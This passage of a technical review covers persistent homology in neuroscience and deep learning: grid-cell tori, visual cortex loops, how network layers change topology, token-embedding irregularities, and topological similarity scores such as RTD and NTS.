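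Hermansen and colleagues found the torus in the grid cell activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel. The mice moved along only one dimension, but the activity still covered a two-dimensional surface, and each cell kept its place on that surface when the mouse later explored an open enclosure. This is hard to explain if the torus comes only from the places an animal visits.

### What the torus depends on

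In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) scored how closely each of Gardner and colleagues' modules resembles a torus, whereas a significance test gives only a yes or a no. They built an ideal version of each barcode by keeping the two longest loop bars and cutting the others to the length of the shortest. They rescaled both barcodes, which removes the problem with squares of different sizes, and defined the score as 1 minus the bottleneck distance between them. They scored cavities in the same way, but kept only the longest bar at full length.

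The scores varied widely among modules that had all passed the significance test, and they also depended on which cells were included. In one session, a module scored 0.75 for loops when di Sarra and colleagues included only its 93 pure grid cells, and 0.23 when they added 73 cells that also responded to head direction. Head direction is a third variable, so the full set should form a more complicated shape than a torus.

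Shifting each spike in time by a random amount of up to about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus. With larger shifts, the torus disappeared somewhere between 100 and 500 milliseconds, depending on the module, although the cells' hexagonal maps of the room hardly changed. A rat takes 3 to 5 seconds to travel from one of a cell's firing locations to the next, so shifts this small barely blur the position at which the cell appears to fire.

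The regular maps alone therefore do not account for the torus in these recordings. Di Sarra and colleagues attribute it partly to brain rhythms with periods of about 125 and 250 milliseconds. In their simulations of independent cells with hexagonal maps, the barcodes resembled the real ones much more closely when firing also rose and fell with these rhythms. This is possibly because the rhythms concentrate spikes into moments of high activity, and the standard analysis keeps only the most active moments. If so, the rhythms might make the torus easier to detect without creating it.

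### How many cells and how many samples

Simulations give a rough idea of how much data this analysis needs. Kang and colleagues generated grid-cell activity along a rat's recorded path and counted a run as a success if exactly two loops were above the largest gap. About 20 perfectly regular cells were enough if the recording lasted at least 100 seconds. Realistic spiking noise raised the number to about 80. These figures are optimistic because the criterion ignores the torus's cavity, so a figure eight would also pass.

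When the simulated firing locations were too irregular, no number of cells was enough to detect the torus, because each new cell added more irregularity than information. Kang and colleagues also combined the activity of several cells with random weights, to simulate an electrode that could not separate them, and the success rate barely changed. This result doesn't carry over directly to fMRI, since a voxel pools so many neurons that their different preferences may cancel out.

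Mixing different cell populations in one analysis can hide their loops. Hermansen and colleagues combined 483 grid cells from one of Gardner and colleagues' rats and obtained a shape they could not interpret. They then grouped cells whose activity rose and fell together. One group of 75 cells produced three loops, two for position and one for head direction.

For experiments with separate stimuli, Brown and Farivar suggest using at least about twenty stimuli, which they call an informal assessment. Computing time also limits the number of points that can be analyzed. In the worst case, doubling the number of points multiplies the work by 64 for loops and by 512 for cavities, according to the formula that Damrich and colleagues give. Studies with long recordings therefore usually thin their data first, which can remove the points that close a loop.

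### Noise in many dimensions

Noise hides loops differently depending on the number of dimensions. Damrich and colleagues showed this with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, which fills in the loop too early. In 50 dimensions, hardly any points end up in the middle, but the distances between points all become similar.

As in the earlier example of 100 noisy voxels, noise inflates every distance. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 in each of 50 dimensions adds 6.25 to each squared distance on average, so two points from the same place on the circle appear about 2.5 apart, and two from opposite sides appear about 3.2 apart instead of 2. This constant increase could be harmless by itself, because the threshold can rise past it. But the noise also makes the squared distances vary, with a standard deviation of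 1.25 or more. As a result, a random pair from opposite sides of the circle appears closer than a random pair from the same place about 4% of the time. With half a million pairs, that produces thousands of false links across the middle.

In Damrich and colleagues' tests with 50 dimensions, persistent homology on ordinary distances completely failed to detect the loop once σ reached about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, it failed in about 30 or more dimensions.

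This seems to conflict with the finding that more cells help, but Sansford and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. They define intrinsic dimension as the total variance of the responses divided by the variance in the most variable direction. In their model, persistence diagrams recover the true shape if this number is much larger than log n, where n is the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, log n is 6.9. A simulated circle was unrecognisable at an intrinsic dimension of 3 and clear at 20.

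Adding neurons helps persistent homology detect a circle if the new neurons respond to the hidden variable, and can hurt if they do not. In Sansford and colleagues' model, every new neuron responds to that variable, so the squared distances due to the circle grow in proportion to the number of neurons, while the scatter due to noise grows only with its square root. In Damrich and colleagues' test, the circle always occupies two dimensions, and any others contain only noise.

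One remedy is to discard the noisy dimensions before computing distances, as Gardner and colleagues did by keeping six principal components. Rybakken and colleagues warn that keeping too few components can make separate parts of the shape overlap and create false loops.

Another remedy is to replace straight-line distances with distances through a graph of nearest neighbours. Damrich and colleagues found that shortest paths through the graph worked only slightly better than straight lines, probably because a single false link across the circle is enough to close the loop too early. They recommend two "spectral" distances that depend on all the links at once. The diffusion distance between two points is small if random walks starting from them are likely to reach the same places after a given number of steps. Effective resistance treats every link as an electrical resistor and measures the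 resistance between two points, which is low when many short routes join them.

Effective resistance is useful only on a dense graph. In the unpinched twelve-stimulus loop, a false link of length 1 across the waist cuts the shortest path between the two facing stimuli from 6 to 1 and the resistance from 3 to 0.75. Resistance therefore gives little protection when only one link joins each pair of neighbours. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a graph of 1,000 points, each linked to 15 neighbours. The shortest paths changed drastically, but the resistances hardly changed.

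The two spectral distances, effective resistance and diffusion distance, recovered the circle at noise levels where straight-line and shortest-path distances failed. They also did best on six gene-activity datasets where biologists already knew how many cycles to expect. On a torus with 1,000 points, the shape expected of grid-cell activity, effective resistance was no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance was worse, although both improved with denser sampling. The comparison used each method's best settings for each dataset, which an analyst could not have chosen without knowing the true shape.

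### Shapes in visual cortex

The evidence from vision is more mixed. Singh and colleagues reported in 2008 that activity in the primary visual cortex of macaques formed circles and spheres, both during natural films and without any stimulus. The spheres may arise because neurons respond to both the orientation and the fineness of stripes. Orientation alone gives a loop, and varying the fineness extends the loop into a tube. If the responses stop depending on orientation for the finest and coarsest stripes, the tube closes at both ends to form a sphere.

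Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* that each set of points they analysed came from only five cells, and that nobody has a clear way to relate the shapes of these sets to what the mice were seeing. A later study of mice used many more cells but only eight directions of motion, and found circles as well as many structures that were more complicated.

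Beshkov and colleagues analysed other researchers' recordings of up to 50,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice, which were shown gratings and a cartoon image at many random angles. They averaged the responses within bins of about 3 degrees, giving roughly 120 points around a full turn. With straight-line distances between points, most of the persistence diagrams had three or more significant loops. With shortest paths through a graph of nearest neighbours, they found a single loop in every case except one, a low-contrast stimulus that produced two.

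They attribute the difference to the strong curvature of the responses. If each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles, two angles further apart than that range evoke patterns with almost no active neurons in common. All such pairs are about equally far apart, so noise determines which link first. Shortest paths avoid most of these direct links. Averaging over many trials removes much of the noise that produces false links, which probably also explains why shortest paths worked better here than in Damrich and colleagues' tests. Unlike the ring and torus in sleep, however, this loop may just reflect the set of stimuli, which the experimenters had arranged in a circle.

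### Loops without labels

A persistence diagram does not record which stimulus corresponds to which point. Suppose one system places a cat, a dog, a car and a bus at successive corners of a square, and another swaps the dog and the car. The two systems have identical persistence diagrams, but their RDMs have a correlation of −0.5.

Brown and Farivar see this as an advantage because it lets them compare experiments with different stimuli, or different numbers of stimuli, although they warn that the number of points affects the diagrams. They have used the method to compare human, monkey and network representations. But when two systems have received the same stimuli, ignoring the labels discards much of the evidence. For example, a network layer whose loop follows the colours of the images would match a brain area whose loop follows their orientations.

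In the mouse recordings, some neurons respond equally to gratings 180 degrees apart, so their response patterns go round the loop twice as the stimulus makes one full turn. The patterns of neurons that distinguish all the angles go round once. Both groups produce one loop in the diagram, even though only the second distinguishes opposite directions. An analyst who knows the angles can separate the two cases by using only those from one half of the circle, which should still produce a closed loop for the first group but an open one for the second.

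Some methods can restore the labels. Most software can list stimuli that lie on a given loop, but many different sets of stimuli can represent the same loop, so the list is only a rough guide. Rybakken and colleagues' method assigns an angle to every response pattern, which researchers can compare with a known variable or with the angles from another system. *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations* (2025) addresses the related problem of following a loop from one population of neurons to another, including between grid-cell modules whose geometries do not match.

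## How network layers change the topology of their inputs

A loop in the responses of one network layer can be missing from the responses of the next, although both layers process the same stimuli. Standard layers are continuous functions, which have no sudden jumps. A continuous function preserves the topology of any closed and bounded set if it never sends two different points to the same place. A layer can therefore change the topology of such a set only by merging distinct points.

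A closed set includes its own end points, and the rule fails without this condition. For example, suppose the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 are wrapped once around a circle. This turns an open line into a loop without merging any of the numbers. If the set includes 1, the wrapping merges it with 0. Sets of images usually meet both conditions, because pixel values have fixed limits.

### Merging by ReLU and pooling

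Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to both coordinates of a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The upper right quarter stays where it is. The upper left quarter becomes a vertical line from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the lower right quarter becomes a horizontal line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The lower left quarter collapses to (0, 0). The result is still a closed loop, because the points that merged form a single arc of the circle.

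If the circle's centre is at (0, −2), every point has a negative second coordinate, which becomes 0. The left half of the circle collapses to (0, 0), and the upper and lower parts of the right half map to the same points. Only the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) remains, so the loop is gone.

Merging can also create a loop. A small gap in the lower left quarter of the first circle makes it an open arc, and ReLU closes the arc by sending both ends to (0, 0).

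Max pooling replaces the responses of a group of units with the largest one, so it merges (3, 1) with (3, 2). It reduces the two coordinates of the first circle to a single number between −0.71 and 1, which turns the loop into a line segment. Average pooling merges (3, 1) with (2, 2). But an image network has many pooling groups, and two images merge only if they give the same result in every group. A layer's weights can also merge inputs, for instance when 15 units feed into two.

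Some other activation functions do not themselves merge different inputs. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and never takes the same value twice. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.2 instead of setting them to 0, so dividing a negative output by that factor recovers the input.

### The claim that layers simplify each class

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, proposed that classifiers work by simplifying the topology of each class as it passes through the layers. They built three datasets, each with two entangled classes, and tracked the Betti numbers of one class:

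| Shape of the tracked class | Position of the other class | Clusters | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine discs | Around the discs | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine solid rings | In nine rings linked through them | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nine hollow spheres | Inside and outside each sphere | 9 | 0 | 9 |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design until each made no errors on the training data and about 0.01% errors on new data. To compare layers with different scales, they linked each response pattern to its nearest neighbours (14 for the discs and 35 for the other shapes) and measured the distance between two patterns as the number of links between them. They then counted clusters, loops and cavities at a threshold of 2.5 links. They chose settings that gave the correct counts for the inputs and used them in every layer.

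The Betti numbers fell with depth on all three datasets, usually to those of a single cluster with no loops or cavities. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which sometimes raised them from one layer to the next. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. In networks with fewer layers, the Betti numbers fell mostly in the last few layers.

Naitzat and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, including images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 50 numbers and trained networks to tell one digit from the rest. These are the total numbers of clusters, loops and cavities for the digit 0, at the lowest of three thresholds:

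| Activation function | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |

The totals depend heavily on the threshold. For the same input images, the total was 525 at a threshold of 1.5, 6 at 2.5 and 1 at 3.5. At the highest threshold there was nothing left to simplify, and the tanh network ended with a total of 3.

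Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's advantage to its ability to map different inputs to the same output. Tanh cannot do this in exact arithmetic, so they suggest that it changes topology through rounding. In single precision, a computer rounds the tanh of any number above about 9 to exactly 1, so all these inputs give the same output.

But rounding does not explain the leaky ReLU results. Layers 1 to 9 of the digit networks all had ten units, and almost every ten-by-ten weight matrix is invertible. If the matrices in these networks were invertible, no inputs merged between layer 1 and layer 9, so the true topology stayed the same. Yet the measured total fell from 340 in layer 1 to 1 in layer 8. Most of that fall must therefore have come from changes in distance.

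### How a total can fall without merging

Naitzat and colleagues chose neighbour graphs because they don't change when a layer scales all distances by the same factor. But they can change when a layer shrinks some distances more than others. Suppose eight responses lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Linking each to its two nearest neighbours gives two separate groups. If the next layer shrinks the gap between the groups from 7 to 0.5 and keeps the spacing within each group the same, the responses on either side of the gap become nearest neighbours. The graph then has one group instead of two, although no responses have merged.

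Denser sampling can expose the error, as it can with near misses between two strands. If each group had a response every 0.1 units, the two nearest neighbours of any response would be at most 0.2 away, and the graph would again show two groups. Naitzat and colleagues, however, counted features using only a quarter to a third as many points as they used to train the networks.

### Finding the merged inputs directly

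Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, avoids distances between responses by working out which inputs a ReLU network merges. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, according to which units are active. Within each region, the network is an affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift. This leaves only two ways to merge inputs:

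- The function for one region can flatten it into fewer dimensions, as ReLU did to the lower right quarter of the plane.
- The functions for two regions can send them to overlapping places. For example, the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which merges 3 with −3 without flattening either side.

The earlier paper *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) concentrated on flattening. Beshkov proves that overlaps alone determine the number of holes if the part of the data in each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The circle centred at (0, −2) fails this condition because its right half, which lies in a single region, is a curved arc, and flattening alone destroys the loop. A filled disc in the same place meets the condition and has no hole before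 or after flattening.

To find the overlaps, Beshkov takes a data point in one region and searches another region for a point with exactly the same output. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. The method then glues the matching inputs together and counts the holes in the result.

Beshkov repeated the experiments on the discs, rings and spheres with 7,500 to 8,000 points per dataset. The Betti numbers again fell rapidly under the neighbour-graph method, but they fell more slowly in all three datasets when only overlaps were counted. Flattened regions were rare, so they probably do not explain the difference. Much of the early simplification therefore seems to have been a change in the distances between points.

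In another test, networks learned to trace curves. Persistent homology detected a loop in one curve that nearly closed on itself, although the network never gave the curve's two ends the same output. The overlap method correctly found no loop.

The overlap method searches only regions that contain data, so it can miss mergers with inputs that the sample left out. It also skips regions that are far apart to save time, which may hide more mergers. It can report a false merger because the matching point it finds may be an input that could never occur in the data. The method requires the topology of the inputs to be known, which is easy for artificial rings but not for photographs, and it takes too much computation for most networks in practical use.

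Exact merging may also be the wrong criterion for comparing a network with a brain, because noise in the brain can make a tiny gap as useless as no gap. A fall in Betti numbers caused by shrinking distances may therefore be informative, provided that it does not depend on the number of stimuli used.

A classifier does not always need to simplify the topology of its inputs. If two rings lie side by side, a straight line can separate them and leave both loops intact. Concentric rings in a plane must be changed before a line can separate them. Naitzat and colleagues describe folding each ring into a quarter of a circle by taking the absolute value of both coordinates. If the radii are 1 and 2, the coordinates then add up to at most 1.41 on the inner arc and at least 2 on the outer one, so a straight line can separate the arcs. Lifting one ring into a third dimension would also make the rings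 separable, without removing either loop.

### Larger networks and conflicting trends

In later measurements, topological complexity did not consistently fall with depth. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes a study by Wheeler and colleagues (2021) that contradicted the results of Naitzat and colleagues. In ReLU networks with 11 layers, complexity rose through the first layers and fell through the last. In networks with seven layers and a narrow middle, it fell at first and then rose on average towards the output. Both designs classified their training data almost perfectly.

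Wheeler and colleagues, however, measured complexity with a score that gives more weight to features with longer lifetimes. For a single loop, the score is proportional to the lifetime to the power of 1.5, so a layer that doubled every response would multiply the score by about 2.8 without changing the topology. Their preprocessing of the responses, which varied between experiments, may have removed some of these effects of scale.

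Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, studied image classifiers that are closer to those in practical use. The images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with up to 500 training images per class. Świder rescaled each response pattern to the same mean and variance, and counted every loop and cavity in the persistence diagrams:

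| Network | Change in the number of loops with depth |
|---|---|
| VGG19, a plain convolutional network | Rises between the 4th and 8th convolutional layers, then levels off |
| ResNet18 and ResNet50, whose connections skip over layers | Rises, most steeply in the last of four stages |
| Vision transformer | Rises to about 500 by the 4th block, then falls to about 300 by the 11th |

Of these networks, only the vision transformer had been pretrained on other images, so the difference may not be due to its architecture.

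These counts include many brief loops, which even random points produce. The apparent rise with depth also depends partly on the number of images. In the early layers of VGG19, analysing 500 images per class instead of 200 hardly changed the average count, but in the last layers the count grew sharply as Świder added images. A count of all loops can also rise while the number at a fixed threshold falls, so these results do not directly refute the earlier claim. They do show that the claim does not hold for every reasonable measure of topology.

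The differences between layers are nevertheless reproducible. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained 100 copies of ResNet18 from different random starting weights and compared the persistence diagrams of their layers. The distances between one copy's layers correlated at about 0.91 with the distances between that copy's layers and another copy's. Random initialization therefore had little effect on the pattern of distances, although part of that pattern may reflect differences in scale or density.

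### Words with several meanings

Merging can also produce points where a representation is not a manifold. Language models and older text-processing systems represent each word, or fragment of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, argue that ambiguous words pinch the space of embeddings. The word "mole" can mean an animal, a spy or a mark on the skin. If similar meanings have similar embeddings, these three meanings should be far apart, but a system that gives each word only one embedding has to merge them. Near that embedding, the space looks like several sheets joined at a point and cannot be stretched into one flat sheet.

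Removing the point where the sheets meet would separate them, so Jakubowski and colleagues looked for clusters among a word's neighbours, excluding the word itself. They took the word's 50 nearest neighbours, kept only the direction from the word to each one, and used persistent homology to sum the lifetimes of the clusters.

For 100 test words, the score correlated at 0.42 with the number of meanings in human annotations. For 62,049 words with entries in the dictionary database WordNet, the correlation was only 0.09. Jakubowski and colleagues point out that WordNet makes very fine distinctions and that they trained their embeddings on too little text to represent most words well. With 10 neighbours instead of 50, the correlation for the 100 test words was zero.

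The score is also a poor measure of the number of clusters. It is proportional to the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the directions. If 50 neighbours form two compact clusters on opposite sides of a word, with links of 0.1 within each, the tree is about 6.8 long. If all the directions are instead at right angles to each other, with no clusters, it is about 69 long. A word with one meaning but scattered neighbours could therefore score ten times as high as a word with two clear meanings.

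Better evidence comes from a task in which a program groups uses of a word by meaning. Jakubowski and colleagues clustered each word's neighbours and matched the clusters to the surrounding text. This method scored 0.074 on a combined measure of accuracy, close to the 0.078 of the best system in the original competition. The neighbours therefore contain information about separate meanings, but the result does not establish that the space has an exact pinch.

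### A test for irregular tokens

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the embeddings of tokens, the words and fragments that language models take as input. They count how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On an evenly sampled sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the count, so a graph of count against distance on logarithmic axes has a slope of 2. In general, the slope equals the dimension, and near any point of a smooth manifold it should stay constant.

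They also tested a looser model in which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. A thick rope fits this model, because it is three-dimensional at small distances and close to one-dimensional at larger ones. The table shows how many tokens failed each test at a significance level of 0.001:

| Model | Tokens | Failed the manifold test | Failed the looser test at small distances | Failed the looser test at larger distances |
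|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

About one token in a thousand failed the manifold test. Testing every token separately at this level would produce about 50 false alarms for GPT-2 and 32 for Mistral, so the totals are weak evidence without a correction for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues report corrected p-values, and the lowest for each model is below one in a million, so at least the clearest failures are unlikely to be due to chance.

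Even a clear failure does not prove that the space has a crossing or a pinch. Suppose two straight lines of evenly spaced points cross. At the crossing, the count is twice what a single line would give at every distance, so the slope stays at 1 and the test does not detect the crossing. At a point slightly to one side, the slope rises once the distance is large enough to include the other line. But it would rise in much the same way if the lines passed close to each other without touching.

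To exclude such near misses and sharp bends, the test must use only distances below the manifold's reach (τ in the earlier discussion of sample sizes). Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a smooth but strongly curved manifold could fit the data.

Some of the tokens that failed the looser test were words with two grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor". This fits the idea that ambiguity causes irregularities, but many English words have two roles, so a few examples are weak evidence. Llemma and Mistral have the same set of tokens but different irregularities, which suggests that training also affects them.

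Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not remove the irregularities in general, although later layers could use the surrounding words to tell the meanings of "mole" apart. If the set of single tokens is not a manifold, the set of all token sequences of a given length can be one for at most every other length. They also prove that, under certain conditions on its size, a typical transformer keeps all sequences distinct if enough of its output is considered, so the irregularities persist. They therefore predict that prompts with irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they leave the experiments to future work.

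## Topological scores for two representations of the same stimuli

Persistence diagrams do not record which stimulus is which. But if two network layers respond to the same stimuli, an analyst can match their responses one to one and check whether the same stimuli connect at the same thresholds.

Suppose layer A places a cat, a dog, a car and a bus on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, while layer B places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Both layers separate the animals from the vehicles, but the gap between the two groups is 4 in layer A and 2 in layer B.

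### The union of two neighbour graphs

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, combined the neighbour graphs of the two layers into one. At each threshold, their union graph links two stimuli if the distance between them is within the threshold in at least one layer. This amounts to building a single graph from the smaller of each pair's two distances. The example has these numbers of clusters:

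| Threshold | Layer A | Layer B | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| From 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between thresholds of 2 and 4, the animals and the vehicles are separate clusters in layer A but a single cluster in the union. Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) counts this as an interval of length 2. It also counts an interval for each loop in the union that has no counterpart in layer A. The directional score RTD(A, B) is the total length of all the intervals, which is 2 here because points on a line form no loops. Comparing the union with layer B gives RTD(B, A) = 0, because layer B already contains every link in the union. The final score is the average of the two directions:

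RTD = ½ [RTD(A, B) + RTD(B, A)] = 1

Layers can differ in scale, so Barannikov and colleagues first divide each layer's distances by their 0.9 quantile, the value that about 90% of them do not exceed. In the example, the quantiles are 5.5 and 3.5. After rescaling, the gap between the groups is still wider in layer A (0.73 against 0.57), but the two stimuli within each group are now closer together in layer A (0.18 against 0.29). The directional scores change from 2 and 0 to 0.16 and 0.21, so which direction scores higher depends on the scaling. The calculations below omit the rescaling.

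RTD is slow to compute because it requires persistent homology. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the default procedure, which is to average the score over ten random subsets of 500 stimuli.

### Replacing clusters with spanning trees

*RTD-Lite* (Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues, 2025) makes the calculation much faster by ignoring loops. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total length that connects all the stimuli. One way to build the tree is to go through the pairs of stimuli from nearest to furthest and keep a link only if it joins two separate clusters. Each link therefore marks one merger of clusters, and its length is the threshold at which they merge.

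In the example, both trees link the cat to the dog, the dog to the car and the car to the bus. The tree weighs 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 in layer A and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 in layer B. If T is the weight of a tree and min(A, B) is the table of the smaller distances, then

RTD-lite(A, B) = T(A) − T(min(A, B))

The union has the same distances as layer B, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2 in one direction and 4 − 4 = 0 in the other.

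A difference between tree weights works because a tree's weight also equals the number of surplus clusters, those beyond the final one, summed over all thresholds. Layer A has three surplus clusters up to threshold 1 and one from 1 to 4, so its total is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Subtracting the union's total gives the number of extra clusters layer A has compared with the union, summed over all thresholds.

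Tulchinskii and colleagues compared layers by their responses to 50,000 images. RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36 minutes, while RTD ran out of memory.

RTD-lite saves computation but loses all information about loops. Suppose one layer places twelve stimuli on a ring and another places them on a straight line, with neighbours 1 apart in both. Each layer's minimum spanning tree has eleven links of length 1, and so does the tree of the union, so RTD-lite is 0 in both directions. The full RTD is 2.35 in the direction that compares the line with the union, because the ring's loop appears at a threshold of 1 and vanishes at 3.35.

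### Links that both layers share

The two directions of RTD can differ greatly, and averaging them does not explain why. In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu therefore compare the union with the intersection, which links two stimuli only if they are within the threshold in both layers. This uses the larger of each pair's distances. They call the result Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD). Its fast version is

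SRTD-lite(A, B) = T(max(A, B)) − T(min(A, B))

In the example, the larger distances are all from layer A, so SRTD-lite is 6 − 4 = 2, whichever layer comes first.

Wang and Hu state that SRTD-lite always lies between the averaged RTD-lite and a similar average that compares each layer with the intersection. The example contradicts this, because both averages are 1. The statement becomes correct if SRTD-lite is halved.

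Computing the full SRTD still requires persistent homology, but only once instead of once per direction. Wang and Hu also used these scores to train autoencoders to compress images, penalising differences in topology between the images and their compressed versions. On a collection of clothing images, training took 3,494 seconds with SRTD and 7,209 with RTD, and the compression quality was similar.

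### Merge thresholds and path lengths

The spanning tree also gives the threshold at which any two stimuli first belong to the same cluster. This merge threshold is the length of the longest link on the path between them in the tree. In layer A, the path from the cat to the bus has links of 1, 4 and 1, so they merge at 4. In layer B, they merge at 2. *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies* (2026) notes that every chain of links between two stimuli includes a link at least as long as the longest one on their tree path.

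A shortest-path matrix, such as the RGDM that Lin and Kriegeskorte proposed, instead adds up the lengths of the links along the path. If the distances are untransformed and only neighbours on the line are linked, the path from the cat to the bus is 6 long in layer A and 4 long in layer B.

Adding a stimulus can change the merge threshold without changing the summed length. If a fifth stimulus evokes a response at 3 in layer A, halfway between the dog and the car, the merge threshold of the cat and the bus falls from 4 to 2, but the summed length is still 6. A single intermediate stimulus can therefore make two groups look much less separate by merge threshold. Merge thresholds also don't distinguish positions along an evenly spaced curve. On the earlier twelve-stimulus loop, before the pinch, every pair merges at 1, while the shortest paths range from 1 to 6.

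### Comparing the order of mergers

Wang and Hu's second score, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), uses only the order of distances or merge thresholds, so it needs no rescaling by quantiles. It considers the set C of all pairs that have a link in at least one of the two spanning trees. There are two versions:

- NTS-E is the Spearman rank correlation between the two layers' distances for the pairs in C.
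- NTS-M is the Spearman rank correlation between their merge thresholds for the same pairs.

Both versions of NTS range from −1 to 1. In the example, C contains the three neighbouring pairs, with distances of 1, 4 and 1 in layer A and 1, 2 and 1 in layer B. The merge thresholds equal these distances. The clusters merge in the same order in both layers, so both versions equal 1.

Swapping stimuli in layer B shows how the scores use the pairing. All three arrangements in the table have the same persistence diagram:

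| Positions in layer B | RTD-lite(A, B) | RTD-lite(B, A) | SRTD-lite | NTS-E | NTS-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0, dog 1, car 3, bus 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog 0, cat 1, car 3, bus 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Cat 0, car 1, dog 3, bus 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | −1 | −0.67 |

In the second row, the animals still merge with each other before merging with the vehicles, so only NTS-E changes. It falls because the car is now nearer to the cat than to the dog. In the third row, layer B groups the cat with the car and the dog with the bus, and all the scores change.

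Two representations can have an NTS of 1 even if the separation between groups differs greatly. Layer B could narrow the gap between the groups from 2 to 1.01 without changing either version of the NTS. *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies* describes merge distortion, the largest difference between corresponding merge thresholds, which would reflect this change. It would rise from 2 in the original example to 2.99.

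NTS can also change drastically when the representations hardly differ. Suppose the gaps between the four stimuli are 1, 1.01 and 1 in one layer and 1, 0.99 and 1 in the other. The middle gap is the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the second, so both versions of NTS are −1, although the Pearson correlation between the RDMs is almost 1. A score of −1 is unlikely with many stimuli, but the same problem affects any set whose tree links have similar lengths.

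Noise is a particular concern for NTS with brain recordings, because NTS ranks the short distances that make up most of a spanning tree. Topological RSA sets these distances to 0, since their order mostly reflects noise.

### Tests on constructed clusters and rings

Barannikov and colleagues first tested RTD on sets of points whose structure they controlled. In one test, they split a single cloud of 300 points in a plane into 2 to 12 clusters, spaced the clusters around a circle of radius 10, and compared each arrangement with the original cloud. In a second test, they arranged 500 points in one to five concentric rings and compared each arrangement with the five-ring one.

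A good measure, on their view, should change steadily with the number of clusters or rings. They used the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if a score always rises with the number and −1 if it always falls. Tulchinskii and colleagues later added RTD-lite:

| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RTD-lite | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD, which ignores the pairing of points | 0.43 | 0.8 |
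| CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis | 0.14 | −0.2 |

With only five comparisons, a correlation of 0.8 means one pair of arrangements was in the wrong order. IMD did equally well on the rings, so the ring test provides no evidence that the pairing helps.

In the cluster test, RTD-lite produced the reverse of the correct order, rating twelve clusters as closer to the single cloud than two clusters were. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that many clusters around a circle start to resemble one cluster, and they count the result as a success because the absolute correlation is 1. This is generous, since an analyst who did not know the correct order would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

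A simpler explanation for the reversal may be that twelve clusters of 25 points are much sparser than one cluster of 300. In a plane, the weight of a cluster's spanning tree grows roughly with the square root of the number of points. If the twelve clusters are each as wide as the original cloud, their trees together weigh about 3.5 times as much as the tree of one 300-point cluster of that width. After rescaling, most of the short links in the union come from these clusters. The union's tree therefore gets heavier as the number of clusters rises, which shrinks its difference from the tree of the original cloud.

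RTD contains the same cluster intervals as RTD-lite. If the two calculations used the same scaling and averaging, the steady rise that let RTD pass the cluster test must have come from the part of its score that measures loops.

When Wang and Hu repeated the test, SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS all changed in the expected direction. SRTD-lite did so because it uses the intersection. A point's nearest neighbours in the original cloud mostly end up in other clusters, so as the number of clusters rises, fewer pairs of points are close in both arrangements, and the intersection's tree gets heavier faster than the union's.

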